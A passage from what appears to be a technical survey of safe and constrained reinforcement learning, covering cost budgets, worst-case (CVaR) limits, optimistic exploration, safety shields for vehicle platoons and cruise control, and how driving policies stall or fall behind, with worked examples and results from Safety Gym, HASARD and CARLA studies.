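$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

Over a whole episode, a less safe policy can earn at most $D(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ more in task rewards than a safer one, but in at least one state its probability of failure is higher by at least $\kappa$. If the penalty times $\kappa$ exceeds the largest possible gain, failing more often can never be worthwhile. $\kappa$ must be calculated only from policies that differ in safety, since two equally safe routes would otherwise make it zero.

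In the example, $D=2$, the rewards span 1 point and $\kappa=1$, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is exactly right. If the first action has the opposite effect a quarter of the time, and the last step to the goal fails a quarter of the time and has to be repeated, $\kappa$ falls to 0.5 and the formula gives 4. But working out both policies directly shows that any penalty above about 2.33 is enough.

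The formula therefore gives a penalty that is always large enough but not always the smallest that works. This example contradicts the claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. When they tested the same environment, they also found safe policies with smaller penalties at some levels of randomness.

In practice, neither $D$ nor $\kappa$ is easy to measure, so the algorithm instead records the highest and lowest returns the learner has expected from any state so far and uses their difference as the penalty. New estimates can widen this range but not narrow it, so the penalty never shrinks during training.

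The researchers first tested this in a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, where a quarter of the moves were random. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced policies that ended up in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty was a good compromise between avoiding the lava and learning quickly, and it grew when the moves were more random.

A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, with any collision ending the episode. The experiment compared four methods: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard learning algorithm; TRPO with the learned penalty; TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier; and constrained policy optimisation. The last two had a cost budget of zero. Over ten runs each, the three methods without the learned penalty earned high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision.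 The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered returns. With it, the robot still reached its goals but took longer routes, well away from the obstacles.

The theory does not cover the choice between driving and idling, because it applies only to policies that are certain to finish and assumes that any policy that might go on forever has a return of negative infinity. A negative reward at every step makes that assumption true, but a parked car with a return of 0 violates it. The formula therefore gives a crash penalty large enough to deter deliberate crashing, but does not show how large the penalty can get before a car that is free to stay parked would never set out.

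## Simulation experiments on how the constraint is written

Rewriting the constraint can change what a policy does even if the reward stays the same. An engineer can tighten or loosen the budget, apply it to the worst trips instead of the average one, or make the task itself one of the conditions. Simulation suits this comparison because researchers can train the same learner under each version and record its cost and task performance.

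### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and from its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task, a robot drives to one target after another. In Button it has to touch whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it has to move a box to a target. The tasks put marked hazard areas, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins in the robot's way.

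The robot receives a small reward for progress and a larger one for reaching the target. Each step in which it breaks a rule typically adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the usual budget of 25 allows the robot to break the rules in about 2.5 per cent of steps. A robot that stays put receives no reward and usually incurs no cost, unless a gremlin (a moving obstacle) runs into it.

Algorithms differ in how much of this budget they use. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares eight constrained algorithms on the Goal task with the Doggo robot. Two of them ended with a reward and a cost of 0.00. Constrained policy optimisation earned 30 per cent of an unconstrained learner's reward while using half the budget, so the constraint did not prevent the other two from earning a reward.

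### Cutting the budget to zero

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, replaced the budget of 25 with 0 on six versions of the Push task. With a Lagrange multiplier, PPO moved the box to its target in at most 3 per cent of test episodes, and TRPO in at most 11 per cent. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop in performance from earlier work, which had used a budget of 25, to unstable training under the stricter budget.

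Even with a budget of zero violations, PPO with a multiplier broke the rules on five of the six tasks, for an average of 54 steps per episode on one of them. On the sixth task, where the robot was a simulated ant, four of the five comparison methods never broke the rules but also never delivered the box.

Yang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 55 to 88 per cent of episodes, with an average cost below 0.5. The learned policy picks a nearby point to head for, and a conventional planner finds a path there that avoids obstacles, a division of work much like that in the filtered training described earlier. The planner needs to know roughly where the obstacles are, and the obstacles must not move.

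The team also ran a version of the task on a real robot arm, with ten layouts. Neither their method nor TRPO with a multiplier broke a rule. Their method pushed the box to the target in eight layouts, and TRPO did so in none. The TRPO policy did move towards the box, so it did not fail simply by staying still.

Experiments since 2023 cover more kinds of task and show that strict budgets are still difficult but not always ruinous.

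### Tighter budgets in HASARD

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only what a player would see on screen. In Remedy Rush, for example, it collects health items while avoiding poisonous ones, and in Precipice Plunge it climbs down a cave without taking damaging falls. The researchers designed every task so that an agent can avoid all cost.

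PPO trained with a Lagrange multiplier earned less reward under tighter budgets. In some tasks the drop was disproportionately large for the change in the budget.

A harsher version sets the budget to zero, and any violation either ends the episode or brings a severe penalty, such as losing everything the agent has collected. The table gives the average reward on the easiest level. "Constrained" means PPO with a multiplier, and "unconstrained" means ordinary PPO, which ignores cost.

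| Task | Unconstrained, normal rules | Constrained, default budget | Unconstrained, harsh rules | Constrained, zero budget, harsh rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 1.2 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 | 36.4 | 18.1 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243 | 147 | 38 | 194 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 | 21.5 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

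With the default budget, the constrained learner kept between 37 and 82 per cent of the unconstrained reward. With a budget of zero, it earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks.

The harsh rules account for part of that drop, since they also cut the unconstrained learner's reward in most tasks. But in Remedy Rush the unconstrained learner still earned 18.1 under those rules, while the constrained one earned 0.01. One reason may be that the multiplier cannot fall when the budget is zero. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the learner is penalised so heavily for every mistake that it stops trying things before it has found a safe way to earn reward.

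Precipice Plunge is the exception, because there the constrained learner earned more with a budget of zero than with the default budget. Tightening a budget can only remove policies, so it cannot raise the best possible return. A policy that climbs down without falling would have done equally well under the default budget, but the learner hadn't found one.

So at least some of the reward lost under a budget comes from poor training, and other HASARD results support this. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, a human player averaged 36.9 points, while the best constrained algorithm averaged 14.3 at about the same cost. The human also did better in most other tasks.

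The order of training matters too. An agent trained only on the hardest level of Remedy Rush for 300 million steps earned 6.7 points. An agent trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn earned 18.8. Both had the same cost budget, but the second used more of it, with a cost of 4.9 instead of 3.9.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty per unit of cost instead of a budget, and its effect again varied from task to task. In Remedy Rush, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 reduced the reward from 18.3 to 0 because the agent stopped collecting items. In Precipice Plunge, the same change left the reward at about 200.

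### Limiting the average, the worst trips or every step

A budget on the average cost per trip permits rare disasters. The earlier follower met its budget of 0.1 even though one trip in 100 had a cost of 10. To prevent this, researchers often limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of trips. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the follower's five worst trips in 100 have costs of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its CVaR is 2 and a limit of 0.1 would rule the policy out.

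GuardedMaze, a small simulated maze, shows how much the choice matters. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used it with these rules:

- The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and nothing after that. Reaching the goal earns 16 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps.
- The short route passes a spot where a guard may be standing. Passing costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present, and the agent cannot tell in advance.
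- The long route always costs 4.
- The cost limit is 5.

An agent that never arrives loses 32 points. One that arrives, by any route, loses at most 32 and gains 16, so it ends with at least −16. A bonus point in one corner, meant to draw the agent towards the long route, hardly changes this. The table assumes that the guard is present in 15 per cent of episodes.

| Route | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 5% |
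|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Highest | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | At least −16 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | −32 | 0 | 0 |

If the limit of 5 applies to the average, all three choices are allowed and the short route is best. If it applies to the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the long route is best. If the engineer forbids any cost at any step, neither route is allowed, and the best remaining policy never reaches the goal. The maze and the reward are the same in all three cases.

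The share $\alpha$ works as a dial between the average and the worst case. If the guard is present with probability $p$, and $\alpha$ is at least $p$, then the CVaR of the short route is

$$\frac{20p + 2(\alpha - p)}{\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.15$, this is 5 or less only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.9, so the short route passes only when the limit covers nearly all episodes, including good ones.

McCarthy and colleagues measured the effect of this setting in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and episodes of 400 steps. Their risk-averse learner was worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an existing method that learns the whole distribution of future costs and applies the limit to the upper end of that distribution. For the limit on average cost, they used soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier.

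| The limit of 10 applies to | Goal: return | Goal: average cost | Button: return | Button: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 35.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| The worst half | 33.8 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| The worst quarter | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

Limiting the worst half of episodes reduced return very little. Limiting the worst quarter reduced it by a further 5 per cent in Goal but 29 per cent in Button, where some of the obstacles move. The first row makes the ordinary budget look better than it should, because that learner exceeded the budget in both tasks.

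In a third test, the learner had to keep a building at a comfortable temperature for a month with occasional power cuts, while drawing as little as possible from the grid. A limit on the worst 5 per cent of episodes lowered the return from −606 to −1,418. How much such a limit lowers the return depends on the task and cannot be predicted from $\alpha$ or the budget.

### Why a cautious learner takes neither route

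In GuardedMaze with a limit on the worst 5 per cent, the long route satisfies the constraint and scores at least 16 points more than never arriving, so WCSAC should take it. It learned to do so in only six of ten training runs when the guard was present in 15 per cent of episodes, and in three of ten when the guard was present in 10 per cent. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the learner typically fails by getting stuck and taking neither route.

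They think the learner overestimates the cost of the long route, which could happen as follows:

1. The learner passes the guard a few times, finds that the cost is sometimes 20, and correctly rejects the short route.
2. It has little experience of the long route, so its estimate of that cost is rough. The true cost is 4 and the limit is 5, so an error of slightly more than 1 makes the route look forbidden.
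3. The learner then avoids the long route as well and collects no more data about it.
4. Without new data the error stays, and the learner never reaches the goal.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure the cost estimates. Whatever the cause, neither the reward nor the constraint favoured the outcome, so an engineer who checked only those two would have found nothing wrong.

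McCarthy and colleagues propose optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC) as a remedy. It trains several networks to estimate the same cost and treats their disagreement as a sign of inexperience. While collecting data, the agent assumes that uncertain actions have lower costs and higher rewards than the average estimates. The policy it eventually deploys does not use these optimistic assumptions.

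Suppose two networks estimate the cost of the long route at 4 and 8. The average is 6, which is over the limit, so a learner that relies on the average avoids the route. The standard deviation of the two estimates is 2. In the maze, ORAC subtracts twice the standard deviation from the average and gets 2, well under the limit.

It then adjusts the price of cost for this one decision:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (5 - 2)\big).$$

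If the learned multiplier $\lambda$ is 3, the adjusted multiplier is 0, so the agent follows the reward and takes the long route. After a few visits, both networks estimate the route's cost at about 4, and the agent no longer needs optimism to take it. The same optimism does not help the short route once the agent knows it well, because both networks then estimate its worst-case cost at 20.

When the guard was present 15 per cent of the time, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs, and at 10 per cent it did so in eight of ten. ORAC differed from WCSAC only in how it explored, so WCSAC's failures came largely from how it gathered data. The gain was modest in the larger Safety-Gymnasium tasks. With the limit on the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC's return was 32.8 in Goal, against 32.1 for WCSAC, and 11.2 in Button, against 10.1. These differences are smaller than the variation between training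 runs.

Bad estimates can also make a learner too cautious even when it isn't designed to focus on the worst cases. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on harder Goal and Button tasks with an average cost budget of 10. Two existing methods, both deliberately pessimistic about reward and cost separately, ended with almost no cost but a much lower return than the paper's new method. The new method also stayed near or below the budget.

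Suppose, for example, that one network predicts a manoeuvre will earn 10 points at a cost of 8, and another predicts 4 points at a cost of 2. A learner that takes the worse figure for both reward and cost assumes 4 points at a cost of 8. Neither network predicted that combination, and it makes the manoeuvre look much less attractive than either prediction does. The new method accounts for how the two estimates vary together, stays pessimistic about safety, and corrects the excess pessimism about reward.

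### Exploring with a limit on cost

An optimistic agent tries actions during training that turn out to be unsafe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes a method called COX-Q that tries to keep the benefit of optimism with fewer unsafe actions. When the expected cost is within budget, the agent explores in whatever direction it expects to increase reward, but the predicted cost limits how far it goes. When the expected cost is over budget, the agent looks for a change that reduces cost without reducing reward.

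Suppose a car is closing in on an obstacle. Write its possible changes of action as a pair, with the first number for driving faster and the second for steering away. Reward rises in the direction $(1, 0)$ and cost in the direction $(1, -0.5)$. With a multiplier of 3, adding up the two considerations gives

$$(1, 0) - 3\,(1, -0.5) = (-2,\; 1.5),$$

so the car brakes hard and steers away. COX-Q removes the part that would reduce reward and is left with $(0, 1.5)$. The car steers away at the same speed, which also lowers the cost. ORAC uses the plain sum, so a high multiplier can make it brake where steering would have been enough.

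Li and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring in three simulated driving scenarios. Each collision, departure from the road or serious traffic violation counted as 10 against a budget of 0.01 per episode, which allowed one such event in 1,000 episodes. A car that had not reached its goal after 60 seconds timed out. The table shows how many test episodes, out of 2,000 per scenario, ended in a violation or a timeout.

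| Scenario | ORAC: violations | ORAC: timeouts | COX-Q: violations | COX-Q: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 100 | 887 | 103 | 0 |
| Intersection | 19 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| T-junction | 33 | 86 | 21 | 5 |

In the overtaking scenario, the two methods did equally well on violations, but the ORAC car failed to arrive in time in 44 per cent of episodes, while the COX-Q car always arrived in time unless it committed a violation. COX-Q also had about half as many collisions and road departures during training, so the ORAC car's extra caution did not make it safer.

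These figures come from one training run per method, and the ORAC car used Li and colleagues' own adaptation of ORAC, so a gap as large as 887 to 0 may not recur. In Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, where reward and cost rarely conflicted, the two ways of exploring performed about equally well.

No method met the violation budget. The best result was 14 violations in 2,000 episodes, about seven times the number allowed.

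Li and colleagues report that the definition of cost also affected how the car drove. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car drove off the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles. When episodes continued after a violation, the car could sit off the road for a long time and fill the training data with useless experience. Adding a cost for short times to collision sped up early learning but made the final driving worse. The design that worked best gave every serious event the same cost and, in most cases, ended the episode.

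### Rules about time

A total cost ignores the order of events, but some requirements are about order. For example, a follower should set off soon after its leader does. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. With $v_L$ for the leader's speed and $v_F$ for the follower's, this one becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(v_L > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}\; v_F > 0\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}$ means "at some moment within the next $\tau$ seconds". A permanent stall violates this rule but not a limit on collisions.

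An engineer who does not know the right value of $\tau$ may want to learn it from trips that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the follower waited 1, 2 and 4 seconds on the acceptable trips and 9 seconds on the unacceptable one. Every $\tau$ from 4 up to just under 9 fits these labels. However, in the earlier example with a leader at 20 m/s, a follower that waits more than 3.5 seconds will inevitably fall more than 200 m behind. Unless the labelled trips include cases like that one, the learned rule will permit the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

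The form of the rule matters as much as the number in it. A follower that creeps forward for an instant every few seconds satisfies this rule and still falls behind, but it would violate a rule limiting the gap.

### Making the task a constraint

If the only constraint is a limit on harm, an agent can usually satisfy it by standing still, so some researchers write the task as a constraint too. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues proposed constrained learning as a general way to specify behaviour and applied it to video game characters. A designer specifies how often the agent should show each behaviour, and the method finds the weights using Lagrange multipliers. Ishihara and colleagues went further in *Constraints as Rewards* (2025). They replaced the reward function entirely with constraints and taught a robot with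 six wheels and telescopic legs to stand up.

For the follower, the engineer could add a second cost of 1 for every second with a gap above 200 m, with its own budget. A follower that stands still then exceeds this budget, and the multiplier on the second cost rises in each round of training until the follower moves. This counteracts the first multiplier, which can push a learner into idling.

Adding a minimum return also exposes requirements that contradict each other. In the example of idle, careful and fast driving, idling meets a budget of 0, but nothing meets both that budget and a minimum return of 3. The weights on both constraints then keep rising, and training never settles. This is inconvenient, but it shows the engineer that the car cannot meet the specification. Under the original version, training would have produced a parked car and appeared to succeed.

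A task constraint does not distinguish between behaviours that meet it, so a follower with a gap of 199 m does as well as one with a gap of 30 m. Engineers who want a smaller gap still need a reward for it. They also need a measure of progress that the agent cannot satisfy by driving in circles.

### What averages of return and cost hide

Most of these experiments report an average return and an average cost, which often do not show what the agent did. On the Doggo Goal task, a third algorithm also had a reward of 0.00, but its cost was 90 per cent of the budget. That robot evidently spent time in places it should have avoided and made no progress, while the two robots with no cost may have stood still or wandered harmlessly. Similarly, the GuardedMaze success rates do not distinguish a learner that stayed at the start from one that roamed the maze until time ran out.

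Suppose a robot has 100 seconds to reach a goal 10 m away and earns 1 point per metre of progress. All four robots below have an average return of 1 and a cost of 0.

| Behaviour | Distance driven per trip | Time at standstill | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 1 m at 1 m/s, then stalls | 1 m | 99% | 0% |
| Creeps forward at 1 cm/s | 1 m | 0% | 0% |
| Circles at 1 m/s and ends 1 m closer | 100 m | 0% | 0% |
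| Drives to the goal at 1 m/s on one trip in ten, otherwise stays parked | 1 m | 99% | 10% |

Time at standstill distinguishes the robot that stalls from the one that creeps, and distance driven identifies the one that circles. Neither measure distinguishes the first robot from the last. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs the share of completed trips or, better, the results of individual trips.

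The two robots also need different remedies. The one that completes one trip in ten can already reach the goal and may be alternating between two policies that score equally well under the current penalty. The one that circles may be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Few of the studies record such details. Li and colleagues found the 887 failed overtaking attempts because they counted timeouts separately from collisions, but a timeout does not show whether the car stopped or stayed behind the slow vehicle it was supposed to pass.

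Tomilin and colleagues mapped where their agents went, and note that policies with quite different behaviour can have the same reward and cost. Their maps of Remedy Rush show an agent that first wandered at random and then collected items recklessly. Next it hardly moved, to bring its cost below the limit, and later it learned to collect items safely. If training had ended during the third stage, the agent would have met the cost limit by barely moving.

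## Stalling and falling behind in simulated driving

Whether anything stops a follower from falling behind depends on how, if at all, the engineer limits the gap to the vehicle ahead. The upper limit can be part of the safety constraint, a term in the reward, or missing. Simulated platoons and cruise controllers have differed in this choice, and their followers behaved differently.

### A shielded platoon

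The numbers in the car-following example come from a platoon that Bloem and colleagues simulated. One learned policy controlled all the followers, while the leader picked one of its three accelerations at random at each time unit. The reward was −1 if any gap was 5 m or less or reached 200 m. Otherwise it was between 0 and 1 and rose as the cars got closer. A training episode lasted 2,000 time units unless a gap broke one of the limits first.

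The table compares policies without a shield, with a shield added after training, and with a shield in both training and use. No shielded run ended in a crash. The percentages are out of an assumed 1,000 runs for each platoon size. The paper also gives 10,000, but only 1,000 fits its average times before a crash.

| Cars | Unshielded runs that crashed | Reward: no shield | Reward: shield added afterwards | Reward: shield in training too |
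|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 1% | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0% | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 9% | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 98% | 170 | 608 | 342 |

Adding the shield afterwards raised the total reward in three platoons, but only because their runs no longer ended early. The two-car platoon's reward per time unit was about 0.66 without the shield and 0.46 with it, so the shielded cars must have driven further apart.

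The shield has to allow for the worst the leader could do. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and the leader starts to brake while the follower holds its speed for one more second. If both then brake until they stop, the gap shrinks by 20 m in total. The shield can therefore let the follower hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 25 m. If the leader picks its accelerations at random, the probability that it brakes ten times in a row, enough to stop from full speed, is about 1 in 59,000. Bloem and colleagues explain the unshielded policy's higher reward during training by its ability to follow more closely with little risk.

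That does not explain why policies trained with the shield earned 22 to 44 per cent less than policies given it only after training, since both drove with the same shield. The touchdown robots showed the opposite pattern. The platoon's result is consistent with the separation theorem, which does not guarantee that training will succeed. Bloem and colleagues note that their policies had settled in different local optima, and they call for more experiments.

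It is also unclear whether the shield enforced the upper limit. Bloem and colleagues describe only gaps of 5 m or less as unsafe, which suggests it did not. But they also report that every shielded training episode ran its full length, although a gap above 200 m should have ended it. An untrained policy that accelerates and brakes more or less at random would probably fall that far behind eventually. So either the shield kept the followers within both limits, or the episodes did not end as described.

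### When falling behind counts as a violation

In a more recent platoon experiment, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explicitly includes both a minimum and a maximum gap in the safety constraint. Two followers drive behind a leader, and every gap starts at 10. A gap is unsafe if it is 0 or less, or 20 or more. A violation ends the episode and carries a 100-point penalty. Large gaps also reduce the reward before they reach the upper limit.

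With this constraint, a shield can end a stall. Cars in this simulation either stand still or drive at a speed of 2. If the leader drives and the follower stands still, the gap grows by 2 per step and reaches 18 after four steps. If the follower stands still for another step, the gap grows to 20, but if it accelerates, the gap grows only to 19. Only accelerating is safe, so the shield has to make the follower set off. The perfect filter in the earlier example could not do this because it enforced only the lower limit.

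Shielding one car in a platoon is harder because the gap also depends on what the neighbouring cars do. If each car's shield has to be safe against anything the others might do, it will forbid actions that would be safe with a little cooperation. Adalat and colleagues therefore give each car an obligation, such as following conservatively, that the other cars' shields can rely on. Before training, a verification procedure checks each set of obligations as a whole. For the platoon, it considered 12,001 sets and certified 22. The learner then tries the certified sets and favours those that earn the most reward.

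In the tasks where ordinary separate shields were possible, including the platoon, the shields with promises earned more reward than the ordinary ones. Their reward was close to that of a single shielded controller that commands every car. These results measure only reward, so they do not show how large the gaps between cars were.

In another task in the same study, a runner has to pass through doors that stay open only while its teammates stand on pressure plates, and it must always have a way back. Since a teammate might step off a plate at any moment, the ordinary shield, without promises, forbade the runner to enter any doorway. This kept the runner safe, but it could not get past the first door.

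*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) set both a minimum and a maximum following gap for a single car with adaptive cruise control. It measured the gap as headway, the time the car would need to cover the gap at its current speed. A filter kept the headway between 1 and 2 seconds, and the reward was highest at 1.5 seconds.

Headway, the time a car would take to cover the gap to the car ahead at its current speed, is infinite when the car is stationary. A car waiting correctly at a red light, 7 m behind another, would therefore break any upper limit on headway. To avoid this, Li and colleagues treated every speed below 5 m/s as 5 m/s, so a stationary car has to stay between 5 and 10 m from the car ahead. It can wait at a light, but it breaks the constraint if the car ahead gets more than 10 m away.

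Li and colleagues started from a policy with a target headway of 2.5 seconds, which was too long. From the first episode, the filter prevented the learner from following too far back, and across 20 experiments the filtered learner never broke either limit in training. Without the filter, the learner often broke the limits early on. By the end it also followed at about the right distance and broke them only occasionally, so the reward alone was nearly enough to keep it from falling behind.

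The follower could keep to the upper limit because it could accelerate at 3 m/s² and the leader at no more than 1.5 m/s². A loaded truck behind a sports car could not accelerate faster than its leader, so a filter would have no action that guarantees the limit.

### When only the reward keeps the follower close

In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) worked with trucks of 5 to 10 tonnes. Their filter enforces a minimum gap and no maximum. Closeness is one of several terms in the reward, alongside low fuel use, smooth torque, few gear changes and not exceeding the driver's chosen speed. For a gap of $z$ metres, the closeness term is

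$$0.325 \times 0.1^{\,z/350}.$$

The distance term is worth 0.20 per step at 74 m and about 0.09 at 200 m. Falling back from 74 m to 200 m therefore loses 0.11 per step, but the fuel term can vary by almost 0.16, so falling back could increase the total reward if it saved enough fuel. Beyond 350 m the truck's sensor no longer detects the leader, and up to 0.675 per step then depends on driving at the chosen speed. The reward therefore discourages long stalls but leaves the truck some freedom to follow at a greater distance.

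The trained policy did not use that freedom. Its average gap was 74 m on a simulated highway, against 95 m for a conventional controller, and 39 m in town, against 42 m. It also drove about 8 per cent further than the conventional controller on the same fuel. A second policy, trained without the filter but with penalties for coming too close and for crashing, had gaps of 73 m on the highway and 38 m in town. Training behind a filter therefore barely reduced this follower's performance, unlike the platoon's.

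Whether 74 m is close enough depends on the task. At the chosen speed of 25 m/s, a car covers that distance in about three seconds, which would exceed the two-second limit in the cruise-control study by Li and colleagues. Hailemichael and colleagues only wanted a gap small enough that few other drivers would cut in.

The filter itself can also hold a following car back. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) compared a fixed filter, or shield, with one that a verifier updates as the policy learns. In their cruise-control task, only a crash is unsafe, and the aim is to follow the lead car as closely as possible. In the example trajectories, all the cars first accelerate towards the lead car, and the car with the fixed shield slows down earliest. The car with the updated shield closes the gap faster and brakes later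 without crashing, so the fixed shield was more restrictive than necessary. Two cars without shields crash.

### Remedies for stalling

A car that stalls in city traffic may have no vehicle ahead from which to measure a gap, so designers of driving policies have added other remedies. Many test them in CARLA, an open simulator of urban streets. The simplest remedy is a penalty for standing still. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a car to drive a 232 m loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Its policy was a table with one value for each combination of situation and action, and it chose an action every 0.2 seconds. The car gained 1 point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for a collision or for leaving the road. It also lost 0.1 for each decision and another 0.4 for each decision spent at an unnecessary standstill. The extra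 penalty was limited to unnecessary stops because the car is supposed to stop for the pedestrian.

These values allow a rough estimate of how much the standstill cost changes. The discount factor is 0.98, so standing still forever is worth $-0.5/0.02 = -25$ points, or −5 without the standstill cost. A car that completes the loop at 5 m/s earns about 45 points after discounting, of which the distant goal bonus contributes less than half a point. Suppose the car's next manoeuvre ends off the road with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to a complete loop. Setting off is then better than standing still if

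$$45(1-p) - 100p > -25,$$

which holds for $p$ below 48 per cent. Without the standstill cost, the limit is 34 per cent. A driver that leaves the road less than a third of the time should therefore set off in either case, and the cost mostly helps a beginner.

Irfan and colleagues' policy reached the goal from 33 of 40 test positions, but they trained every version of it with a penalty for standing still. They also trained it on demonstrations from a rule-based driver, which gave it examples of moving off. The result shows that a policy trained with this penalty can drive, but not that it would have stalled without it.

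*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) uses a deadline instead. The car has to drive 150 m along a straight road behind two vehicles that keep braking. If it does not start driving soon enough, the episode ends with the same penalty as a collision. The reward for progress also falls from about 5 points per metre at the start to 3 at the time limit. Otherwise the car could wait for the vehicles ahead to clear the road and then drive without risk.

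Ignoring discounting, this reward makes idling the worst thing the car can do. A car that never starts receives only the penalty, while a car that drives 50 m and then crashes receives the same penalty plus the points for 50 m. As with the main version of CaRL's reward, driving earns more than idling at any crash rate, even when no policy could complete the trip safely.

A large penalty for low speed can even arise from a change of units. In the cruise-control study, Li and colleagues penalised the squared headway error in seconds above 5 m/s but in metres below it. The penalty for the same gap therefore becomes 25 times as large when the follower slows past 5 m/s. A follower 50 m behind its leader loses about 12 points per step at 10 m/s and about 1,800 at 4 m/s. This strongly discourages slow driving, which may partly explain why even the unfiltered learner kept up.

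The bluntest remedy for stalling is a minimum speed. A policy cannot stall if it can steer but not slow down, though an experiment on imitation learning shows the drawbacks of this restriction.

### The inertia problem

Driving policies trained without a reward can also stall. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded drives. Such policies often stop, for instance at a traffic light, and never set off again. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They credit Codevilla and colleagues, who described it in 2019 and traced it to a misleading correlation in the recorded drives.

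Suppose an expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording contains five decisions per second. The expert stays stopped in the first 149 of these 150 decisions and sets off in the last. A policy that has learned "if stopped, stay stopped" matches the expert 99.3 per cent of the time without using the light at all. In training it scores almost as well as a policy that does use the light, but when it drives, it never sets off again after stopping.

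Samsami and colleagues measured stalling with an inertia rate, the share of trips that fail because the car has almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. Their collision rate is the share of trips that end in an accident with another car. They tested several policies on 100 trips in each of two CARLA towns. All training data came from Town01.

Three of the policies follow paths planned by DIM, an existing imitation method, and differ only in how they set their speed. The first uses DIM's own speed, the second drives at a constant speed, and the third, called CIM, predicts a suitable speed from images of the surrounding traffic. CIM compresses the images into 128 variables and keeps only the two that help to predict the expert's speed, both of which relate to nearby cars. RIP, an earlier method, uses several models to plan more robustly in unfamiliar situations.

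| Policy | Town01: stalled | Town01: collided | Town02: stalled | Town02: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| CIM | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| CIM with all 128 variables | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| CIM with a poorer image model | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The constant speed eliminated DIM's stalling but nearly tripled its collisions in Town01. CIM with a poorer image model rarely collided because it was usually stationary. Samsami and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a car that uses more throttle stalls less but collides more. However, CIM stalled and collided less than DIM in both towns, so a better choice of speed can reduce both problems.

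A collision also ends the trip, so a car that has crashed can no longer stall. Among trips without a collision, DIM stalled in 40 of 75 in Town01 and 30 of 56 in Town02, just over half in each town. Its overall stall rate was lower in Town02, at 30 per cent compared with 40 per cent in Town01, because it crashed more often there before it could stall.

Samsami and colleagues rank the policies by the sum of the two rates. This counts standing still for 15 seconds as equal to hitting another vehicle, although few passengers would consider them equally bad. By that measure, the constant-speed car, which crashed on 71 per cent of trips, beats the version of CIM that stalled on 77 per cent and crashed on 4 per cent in Town01.

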